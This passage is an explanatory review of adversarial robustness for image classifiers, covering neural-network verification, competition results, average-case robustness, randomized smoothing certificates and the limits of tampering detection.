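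CLEVER, a popular alternative, estimates the constant L from samples. It draws batches of random points around x, records the steepest gradient in each batch, and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima to estimate the steepest gradient anywhere in the neighbourhood. The resulting radius is not proven, because if the samples miss the steepest spot, L comes out too small and the radius too large, which overstates robustness. Siedel and colleagues tried CLEVER as the lower end of their bracket but found it disappointing, and they regard only the upper bound from attacks as guaranteed.

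Bound propagation gives a real proof by following the whole ε-ball through the network at once. Consider a network with a one-number input x and two hidden neurons, each of which applies the ReLU function, max(0, t). Let the lead of the predicted class be

$$g(x) = 0.2 + \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

and let the ball run from −1 to 1. The prediction is stable if g stays above zero throughout. Interval arithmetic notes that the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so g is at least 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3. That proves nothing. It is also too pessimistic, because the first ReLU is 0 only when x is at or below 0, and the second is 0.5 only when x is 1.

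Linear bound propagation keeps some of the connection between the two neurons by bounding each with a straight line in x. Over this ball, the first ReLU is at least 0.25x and the second is at most 0.25x + 0.25. The x terms cancel and leave g ≥ −0.05, which is closer but still doesn't prove that g stays positive.

Branch and bound completes the verification by splitting the problem at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. For x below 0.5, that ReLU is 0 and g is at least 0.2. For x from 0.5 upwards, both ReLUs are linear and g is exactly 0.7. The lead g is positive in both branches, so the prediction is stable throughout the ball.

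The tool α,β-CROWN applies this method to networks of realistic size. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the α part searches for the best slopes of the bounding lines (0.25 for the first ReLU in the example), and the β part feeds the information from each split back into the bounds. A graphics processor does the arithmetic. Randomized smoothing instead certifies a noise-averaged version of the classifier, without analysing the network's layers.

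### Why exact distances are hard to compute

Branch and bound always reaches an answer for a ReLU network given enough time and exact arithmetic, because the network is linear once every neuron is fixed as on or off. But if n neurons can switch within the ball, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to rule out, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty for every network, because small ReLU networks can encode a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(B − A − C) outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. Further neurons can reject inputs other than 0 and 1. Finding an input that produces a certain output then means solving the 3-SAT problem. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for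 all its instances would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found such a method for any of them.

This describes the worst case, and many actual cases are easy. Ladner and colleagues' competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. Another of its benchmarks contains networks that give aircraft collision-avoidance advice, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first checked these networks, some of the 186 instances took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds.

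The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network computes its function. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that more neurons can switch inside the ball, but every input gets the same output. The boundary and every r(x) therefore stay the same. The two best tools still solved all 120 instances, while n2v solved only 33.

Suppose the best proof for one image shows that the prediction is stable up to a radius of 3/255, and the smallest known perturbation that changes the prediction has size 11/255. We then don't know whether the prediction is stable at the standard budget of 8/255. A better attack might lower the upper bound, or a better proof might raise the lower bound, but the width of the gap doesn't show which bound is loose. A verifier that always reaches an answer could close the gap by testing 7/255, then 5/255 or 9/255 depending on the result, and so on, but each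 test may take hours.

Rounding can also affect results very close to the boundary. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers run networks with limited precision, so two programs can give different top classes when two classes are nearly tied. The 2026 competition accepted a claimed flip as valid only if a fixed reference program confirmed it exactly. If the output missed the requirement by at most 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its result could not overturn another tool's proof.

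### From single distances to robust accuracy

In terms of boundary distance, robust accuracy at radius ε is a simple count over the n test images:

$$\text{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } r(x_i) > \epsilon \,\}$$

Suppose a model misclassifies one of five test images, and the other four have ℓ∞ distances of 2, 5, 9 and 14 steps of 1/255 from the decision boundary. Accuracy without perturbation is 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 0% at 16/255.

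A benchmark that reports results at one ε gives a single point on this curve. Siedel and colleagues object that this can hide large differences between models. A model that is robust to just below that ε on every image scores 0%, the same as a model that is not robust at all. They prefer to report the average distance to the boundary, though a few very distant images can offset many that are almost on it.

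When the exact distances are unknown, replacing each one with a lower bound gives certified accuracy, which is never higher than robust accuracy. Replacing it with an upper bound from attacks gives a figure that is never lower. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks that researchers trained specifically to be easy to certify. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Adding the images that timed out to those with a proof gives the highest robust accuracy each network could have:

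| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
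| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But the verifier ran out of time on more of the wide network's images, so the wide network may still be more robust. At 8/255, the upper and lower bounds on each network's robust accuracy are only about 1.3 points apart.

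### The best results so far

A 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues scores about 74% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still lists it first on *RobustBench* in 2026. *VanillaBench* counted 98 models in this category on the leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024, and another 30 for ImageNet at 4/255. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the top network on RobustBench reaches 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images, after training on 50 million extra synthetic images.

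The 74% from attacks and the 35.49% from proofs are both for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they come from different networks, so they are not upper and lower bounds on any single model's robust accuracy. Part of the difference arises because training a network to be provably robust lowers its accuracy. The certifiable network classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, so even a perfect verifier could not certify a robust accuracy close to 74%.

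The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, compares verification tools, not networks. Tools earn 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lose 150 for each wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and eleven took part in 2026. That year α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6 and PyRAT with 1,813.6. α,β-CROWN completed 1,982 proofs and found 1,182 counterexamples. These totals cover many kinds of property, including controller safety, so they are not a count of images with stable predictions.

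The harder benchmarks show the limits better. One used 60 images for the six networks in the table, including many that α,β-CROWN had solved slowly or not at all. The winner proved 27 of them stable and found flips for 11, leaving 22 undecided. It also proved stability for 123 of 200 instances with small vision transformers, which have two or three layers and about 60% accuracy, but at a radius of just 1/255.

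A tool called ACT claimed to have completed all 200 of those transformer proofs. The benchmark's designers had already removed images for which a strong attack found a flip, and they warn that the remaining images may not expose a verifier that "proves" false statements. ACT gave 10 wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a set that hides flips where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. A certificate can be wrong if the program that issued it has errors, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

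### Verifying a fault detector for satellites

Small networks are easier to verify. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) checked a program that looks for early signs of failure in reaction wheels, the motor-driven disks that turn a satellite. From measurements of spin rate and friction, the program recognises four types of anomaly, A to D, each with three levels of urgency. Ordinary code first condenses the measurements into histograms of how the friction changes. Two neural networks then use these histograms to detect anomalies C and D. Each network has one hidden layer of 10 ReLU neurons, which is small enough for the verifier Marabou to answer every query about it.

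Sensor noise affects the measurements, but Marabou takes as input a range for each bar of the histogram that ordinary code computes from them, and no available tool could compute how the noise carries through that code. The team therefore made 10 perturbed copies of each series of measurements, ran them through the code, and took the lowest and highest value of each bar. Marabou then searched for any histogram within these limits that the network would put in a different class. This took three queries per series, one for each other class, and each query had 13 constraints on 60 variables. Using 100 copies instead of 10 widened the limits by only about 2% and took roughly nine times as long.

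The result is therefore a proof about the network, but only weaker evidence about the whole program. Real noise could produce a histogram outside the limits, which the proof doesn't cover, and a counterexample inside the limits might be a histogram that no real noise could produce. In one case, the limits for Gaussian noise at 0.5% of the signal's amplitude contained a histogram for which the network's output changed from the lowest urgency of anomaly C to the middle one. It is unclear whether an actual wheel could generate that histogram.

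Longuet and colleagues tested only series that the networks had classified correctly, and increased each disturbance step by step. At comparable noise levels, the networks were much more robust to uniform noise than to Gaussian noise, and least robust to Poisson noise. Randomly deleting up to half of the measurements made little difference for most classes. Rescaling the whole signal by more than 2% strongly affected the classification, but much of this effect came from confusion between levels of urgency. When the researchers counted only whether the networks still detected an anomaly, the networks were quite robust to rescaling, but could miss anomalies under strong Poisson noise.

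They also looked for whole regions in which every histogram is guaranteed to get the same class, instead of a ball around one example. For anomaly C, they found such regions for the lowest urgency, the highest urgency and "no anomaly C". All three regions had limits on each bar and on a weighted sum of the bars, and the region for "no anomaly C" also had limits on averages of neighbouring bars. The limits on the weighted sum excluded 11% of the known examples of the lowest urgency, 1.3% of those without the anomaly and none of those of the highest urgency. They found no such region for the middle urgency of C or for any class of anomaly D.

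## Random noise and worst-case perturbations

A prediction can stay the same under almost any random noise and still change under a tiny perturbation in the right direction. Take the linear classifier from the previous section, with 3,072 weights of +0.02 or −0.02, and an image to which it gives a score of 1. The decision boundary is 0.90 away in the ℓ2 norm, but only along the weight vector w. In a random direction, some changes raise the score and others lower it, and they nearly cancel, so a step typically moves the score by only 1/√3072 as much as a step of the same length along w. The boundary is therefore about √3072 ≈ 55 times farther away in a typical random direction, at a distance of about 50. Hardly any valid change to a CIFAR-10 image is longer than that, since turning a black image white is a change of length 55.4.

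Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every entry, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 0.5 × √3072, or about 27.7, which is thirty times the distance to the boundary. But only the part of the noise that lies along w affects the score, and this part is a single normal variable with standard deviation 0.5. It has to reach 0.90 on the side of the boundary, or 1.80 standard deviations, which happens in about 3.6% of draws. (The calculation lets pixels leave their legal range.)

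With σ = 0.1, the noise is still six times as long as the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, but it changes the prediction only about once in 10^19 draws. Someone who knows the weights can calculate that smallest perturbation directly, but would not find it by trying random noise.

### Attacks within a random subspace

Many situations fall between pure chance and a free choice of perturbation. Suppose an attacker can change an image only along m randomly chosen directions and their combinations, but can pick the best perturbation among those. The number of input entries is d. For a linear classifier, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the smallest flip within such a subspace S has a length of roughly

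$$r_S(x) \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r(x)$$

This is because a random m-dimensional subspace captures, on average, a share m/d of the squared length of w, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the minimum. For a single random direction, m = 1 and the factor is √d. With m = 31, about 1% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is only about ten, which gives a perturbation of 9.0 in the example. With a quarter of the dimensions, the factor is 2. The estimate is rough for very small m, because a single random direction may point more or less towards the boundary, but it becomes accurate once m reaches a few hundred.

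The boundaries of deep networks can bend, so Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to boundaries that bend only a little. To measure the bending at each point on the boundary between two classes, they considered the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary at that point and otherwise stays inside that side's region. The smallest radius of all these balls is q, and the curvature of the boundary is κ = 1/q. A flat boundary has zero curvature because the balls can be any size, while a sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R.

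Write $r_k$ for the distance to the boundary with rival class k, and $\kappa_k$ for that boundary's curvature. If every rival whose boundary is reasonably close satisfies

$$\kappa_k\, r_k \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\,\frac{m}{d}$$

then, with high probability over the choice of subspace,

$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r(x) \;\le\; r_S(x) \;\le\; 1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r(x)$$

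Here ζ₁ and ζ₂ are constants that depend on m and on the chosen probability, and both approach 1 as m grows. If m is a hundredth of d, the condition requires the balls to have a radius at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Even linear classifiers have sharp corners where several boundaries meet, but these don't violate the condition because it applies to each pair of classes separately.

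To test the formula, Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 random images for each of four networks: two small LeNet networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the output, both overall and within a random subspace. If the formula were exact, the ratio of the two lengths, divided by √(d/m), would be 1. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10, even when the subspace had a hundredth of the dimensions. The values for individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34 for MNIST.

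The agreement is impressive for a formula derived from flat boundaries, although both lengths are upper bounds because they came from a search similar to DeepFool. The agreement doesn't prove that the curvature condition holds, because the condition is sufficient for the formula but not necessary. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure κ in so many dimensions, so they relied on two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except at the corners.

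Because of the square root, an attacker with only a small choice of directions can still change the output with a small perturbation. In one demonstration, the attacker could use only faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and resized at random. These copies spanned about one dimension in 228, so the formula predicts that the output changes at about fifteen times the minimum length. A combination of the words that was too faint to see made a network classify a photograph as a pineapple.

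### Average-case robustness

Average-case robustness is the share of randomly perturbed copies of an input that keep its prediction. With Gaussian noise, it is

$$p_\sigma(x) = \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = f(x)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, this equals Φ(r₂(x)/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. In the running example with σ = 0.5, it is Φ(1.80), or 96.4%.

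Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, motivate average-case robustness with two inputs, A and B. The model correctly classifies 99% of the ε-ball around A but only 1% of the ε-ball around B. Both inputs fail a test for local stability, because each ball contains at least one point where the prediction changes. But almost any random perturbation changes the prediction at B, while changing it at A usually requires searching for a perturbation that works. Han and colleagues therefore recommend average-case robustness for understanding and debugging models, and worst-case robustness for security.

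The obvious way to estimate the share is to run many noisy copies through the network and count. For the small image networks that Han and colleagues tested, the count took around 10,000 copies per image to settle. They replaced it with a calculation based on linear approximations. As in the first step of DeepFool, the network's lead over each rival k, divided by the length of the lead's gradient, estimates the distance to that rival's boundary. Dividing again by σ expresses this distance in standard deviations of the noise:

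$$\frac{g_k(x)}{\sigma\, \|\nabla g_k(x)\|_2}$$

With two classes, applying Φ to this number gives the answer, but with more classes, adding the chances of crossing each boundary can count some draws of noise twice. In the earlier cat example, the dog boundary was at distance 1 and the truck boundary at 0.5. With σ = 0.5, noise crosses the dog boundary in 2.3% of draws and the truck boundary in 15.9%. If the two boundaries are perpendicular, a few draws cross both, and 17.8% cross at least one. If they are parallel and on the same side of the image, every draw that crosses the dog boundary also crosses the truck boundary, so 15.9% cross at least one. Han and colleagues avoid the double counting by using a multivariate normal distribution that accounts for the angles between the boundaries.

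Their second estimator averages the leads and gradients over a few noisy copies of the input, of which five were enough, and then does the same calculation. This makes the linear approximation fit the whole range of noisy inputs, not just the original input. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on an ordinary processor, counting took 1 hour 41 minutes, the first estimator took 8 seconds and the second took 41 seconds. Han and colleagues report speed-ups of 35 and 17 times, far below what these timings imply. Both estimators became less accurate as the noise grew, and the second was accurate over a wider range of noise for networks trained to have small gradients.

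The softmax probability of the predicted class takes even less computation, but it is a poor substitute for average-case robustness. Han and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish images with high average-case robustness from images with low, and it was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10 test images. The same network was only 58% accurate at distinguishing images with high softmax probabilities from images with low ones. Average-case robustness thus depends on visible features of the image. Images with low robustness tended to show an object in a neutral colour against a similar background, while those with high robustness had bright colours and strong contrast. The CIFAR-10 network was also much more robust on average for frogs than for airplanes, a difference that a single accuracy figure for the whole dataset would not show.

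High average-case robustness doesn't protect a classifier against an attacker. At σ = 0.1, the linear classifier's average-case robustness is too close to 100% for any experiment to detect the difference, but the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction still has size 0.90.

### What errors under noise imply about nearby flips

The link between noise and distance can also run the other way. If noise does change some predictions, how close must the boundary be? Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a correctly classified image and assume that noise leaves its true label unchanged, so that every flip is an error. For a linear classifier that errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, the nearest error is at distance

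$$d = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In the running example, μ = 0.036 and σ = 0.5 give back the distance of 0.90. Ford and colleagues' own example is an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error at 0.23. Noise of that strength moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.54, so a 1% failure rate at that distance goes with an error more than twenty times closer.

They then checked whether real networks behave like this. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues deviated the most, with boundaries farther away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, a picture of a panda, the network classified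 0.1% of copies with noise of σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a flip to that class at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong class found a much closer flip, to "indri", at 0.024. Counting how often noise produces one particular error may therefore miss the nearest boundary.

For noisy images, Ford and colleagues give a theorem that holds for any model. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of the noisy copies (less than half) are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For a given μ, a flat boundary makes this distance as large as possible.

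The theorem doesn't cover the original image. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 lands beyond that distance about 1% of the time. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one, not the 0.23 that a flat boundary would give. For clean images, the argument therefore depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which has to be tested empirically. Ford and colleagues report an exception in which adversarial training on MNIST made a network more robust to small perturbations but no better under noise. They attribute this to a boundary that is not close to linear.

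A noise test is still a useful check on a claimed defence, and it takes little computation. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had only hidden the gradients from attackers. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Moving the decision boundary farther from the inputs would usually have improved it.

### Randomized smoothing

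If few errors under noise go with a distant boundary, one could build a classifier for which this is guaranteed. Randomized smoothing does so by making the answer under noise the definition of the prediction. It starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and defines a smoothed classifier g that returns the class f gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

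Suppose f returns the most common class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same class to every input within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With σ = 0.5, shares of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.64, and shares of 99% and 1% give 1.16.

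The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, where $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). All we know about f is that it answers "cat", say, for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of copies, and g changes its answer only if the share of "cat" falls to a half. The base classifier that loses the most "cat" answers in this move is a linear one, whose boundary is perpendicular to δ and has all the other answers on the far side. For this worst case, the share falls to

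$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

which stays above a half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other f does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for networks of any size and design.

The base classifier in the running example is linear. With σ = 0.5, p_A is Φ(1.80) and p_B is Φ(−1.80), so R = 0.25 × (1.80 + 1.80) = 0.90, which is exactly the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. Smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged because the noise is symmetric and more than half of the noisy copies stay on the original side.

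Earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same classifier. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Lecuyer and colleagues used results from differential privacy, a theory of how to hide individual records by adding noise, and Li and colleagues then improved the bound. Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest that can be proved from the two probabilities alone. Salman and colleagues derived the same radius by showing that Φ⁻¹(p_A) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, meaning that it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. This constant depends only on the noise, however deep the network is.

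### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their certification procedure works as follows:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the input through f and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
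4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise abstain.

The procedure uses fresh copies because choosing the class and estimating its share from the same sample would bias the estimate upwards. In the running example, about 96,440 of the 100,000 copies would keep the class, and the procedure would certify a radius of about 0.89 instead of the true 0.90. With only 1,000 copies, it would certify about 0.8. For each input, there is a chance of up to 0.1% that sampling error makes the certified radius too large.

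Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on p_A stays slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.1, the running example would get a certificate of at most 0.38, although its boundary is still at 0.90.

A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies. The procedure counts the two most common classes and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced such an uneven split. With 100 copies and the same 0.1% error limit, a split of 70 to 30 yields a prediction, while 60 to 40 leads to abstention. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force frequent abstentions with a perturbation slightly smaller than R, which can make the two classes almost equally common without changing the smoothed classifier's true prediction.

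The base network has to be good at classifying noisy images, and a network that has seen only clean ones usually isn't, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, they obtained these results:

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Accuracy without perturbation | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
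| Best σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the picture, so accuracy on unaltered images falls from 67% to 44%. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of about 8 steps in each of 1,000 colour values. At the time, no other method could certify networks for full-size ImageNet images.

### The smoothed model and the original

The certificate holds only for the smoothed classifier g, so someone who computes a radius by smoothing and then deploys the base classifier f has no guarantee. Suppose f gives the wrong class to an image and to everything within 0.01 of it, but the right class everywhere else. Noise with σ = 0.5 almost never lands in a ball that small, so p_A is almost 1, and g classifies the image correctly with a large certified radius. But f is wrong at the image, and a perturbation just over 0.01 changes its prediction.

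Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore also make predictions with g. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which extends smoothing to models with random numerical outputs, lists this among its main limitations. For example, the method doesn't suit a physics simulation whose users need the original model's output rather than an averaged version.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. An ℓ2 certificate covers a whole ℓ∞ ball only if its radius R reaches the ball's corners, which are 1.74 from the center for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certificates at ℓ2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15, which are too small to cover its ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Although its inputs have far fewer dimensions than CIFAR-10 images, perturbations within that budget can reach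 ℓ2 lengths of 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the dataset.

### Cost and validity in recent work

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes training a second network to predict how the base classifier's answers are distributed under noise. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues replace sampling noisy images with calculations on the network's output probabilities. They report stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing, without training on noise, and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi.

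Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, save time by accepting a weaker guarantee. They use a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, and set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled inputs. The guarantee is that in at most 5% of cases, on average over future inputs, the test accepts a prediction that a perturbation has flipped. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of images with 2,000 passes through the network for each. The quick test alone accepted 56.11% with 51 passes, 50 of them to choose the label. Running the full certificate only on images the quick test rejected raised the share to 72.35%, with an average of 829 passes.

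An average guarantee is poorly suited to questions about a single prediction. As Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge, it may not hold for a particular input, class or group, so the failures could all occur on one kind of image. An ordinary smoothing certificate can also fail, but its 0.1% chance of failure comes from the random draw of noise and applies to each input separately.

Other work tries to enlarge the certificates. One approach removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean images from noisy ones, and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to be robust to these errors improved certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10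 and ImageNet. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius by assuming a Lipschitz constant for the base classifier. This radius can be larger than R because the proof that R is the largest possible radius assumes no knowledge of f beyond the two probabilities.

Small changes to the procedure can make the certificate false. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that putting those vote shares into the formula can give a radius that reaches across a decision boundary. In their simplest example, the input is a single number and σ is 1. The filter keeps only copies below −1, which count for class 0, and copies above 1, which count for class 1. By symmetry, the boundary is at 0. At the input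 −0.1, class 0 wins 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the boundary is 0.1 away.

The mistake is to use shares of only the copies that survive the filter. The proof applies to shares of all the noisy copies, and the number that survive changes as the input moves. Among all copies, class 0 has a share of 18.4% and class 1 has 13.6%, which gives R = 0.1, the exact distance. The correction needs no extra passes through the network and doesn't change the predictions. Khilji and colleagues also confirmed label changes inside the uncorrected radii of AuditVotes, a published confidence filter. They prove that the uncorrected formula is valid if the filter keeps a convex set of copies, such as everything inside a box.

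## Whether a stable prediction can be trusted

Suppose a bank's software reads a handwritten digit on a cheque as a 7. The prediction may be brittle, meaning that a slight change to the scan would have produced a different digit. Someone may have tampered with the scan, the digit may really be a 1, or the mark may be a coffee stain, unlike anything in the training data. Researchers treat these as four separate detection problems, and *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) explains how they differ. The boundary distance r(x) directly measures only brittleness. Whether it also indicates tampering depends on how far an attacker could have moved the input, and whether it indicates an error or an unfamiliar input depends on the model and the data.

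### What stability proves about tampering

Write x for the input that the software receives and u for the untampered original, which the software never sees. If the model is stable at x out to a radius of ε, and the attacker changed the input by at most ε, then u is inside the stable ball and gets the same class:

$$r(x) > \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \|x-u\| \le \epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(u) = f(x)$$

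Someone may have tampered with the input, but that didn't change the answer. The proof requires stability at x, the input that arrived, so we don't need to know u.

An exact check also catches every successful attack within its radius. Suppose the original image is 3/255 from the decision boundary, and the attacker uses a budget of 8/255 to end up 5/255 beyond it. A check at 8/255 flags the altered image as unstable, but a check at 4/255 misses it. To guarantee detection, the check's radius must be at least as large as the attacker's budget, which the defender usually has to guess.

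A stability check can't distinguish a tampered input from an unaltered one near the decision boundary. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested classifies 92.16% of unaltered images correctly, and 67.73% under attack at 8/255. A system that refused every image with an unstable prediction would therefore refuse at least 24% of the unaltered test images despite having classified them correctly. For a smaller network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, the figure is at least 45%.

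Marro's degree thesis, *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (2022), presents a defence based on this idea, called Counter-Attack. It attacks each incoming input and estimates the distance to the boundary from the size of the smallest perturbation it finds that changes the prediction. Marro proves that running this check exactly is NP-complete, while fooling it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which is probably harder. The defender looks for one small perturbation that changes the prediction, but the attacker has to find a misclassified input whose prediction no small perturbation would change, which means solving the defender's problem for every candidate. Such an input can exist only if the attacker may change the original input by more than the check's radius. These are worst-case results, and many actual cases may be easy, as with verification.

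Exact attacks are too slow for large networks, so Marro also measured how well seven ordinary attacks estimate the distance to the decision boundary. On about 2,200 MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and six small networks, they overestimated the true distance by 2% to 5% on average. Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates here because an image that is 7.8/255 from the boundary may appear to be 8.1/255 away and pass a check at 8/255. A defender can allow for the typical error by requiring a larger estimated distance. But the error on a single image can exceed the average, and an attacker can look for inputs on which the defender's estimate is poor.

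Defences that look for other signs of tampering have a poor record. Marro lists defences that hid the model's gradients, trained detectors to recognise adversarial examples, or combined several weak defences. Other researchers broke all of them, often with small changes to existing attacks.

A proof that Tramèr published in 2022 helps to explain this record. Suppose a classifier has a detector that never raises an alarm on an original input, and that for any tampering up to ε the system either answers correctly or raises an alarm. Given a received input x, we could search the ball of radius ε/2 around x for a point that raises no alarm, and return the classifier's answer for that point. If the attacker moved the input by at most ε/2, the ball contains the original, so there is at least one such point. Every point in the ball is within ε of the original, so the answer returned is correct.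 Such a detector would therefore give us a classifier that is robust to changes of up to ε/2, although the search might be far too slow to use. Since robust classifiers have proved so hard to build, a simple detector that seems to work at a large ε deserves suspicion.

### The logit margin as a quick test for brittleness

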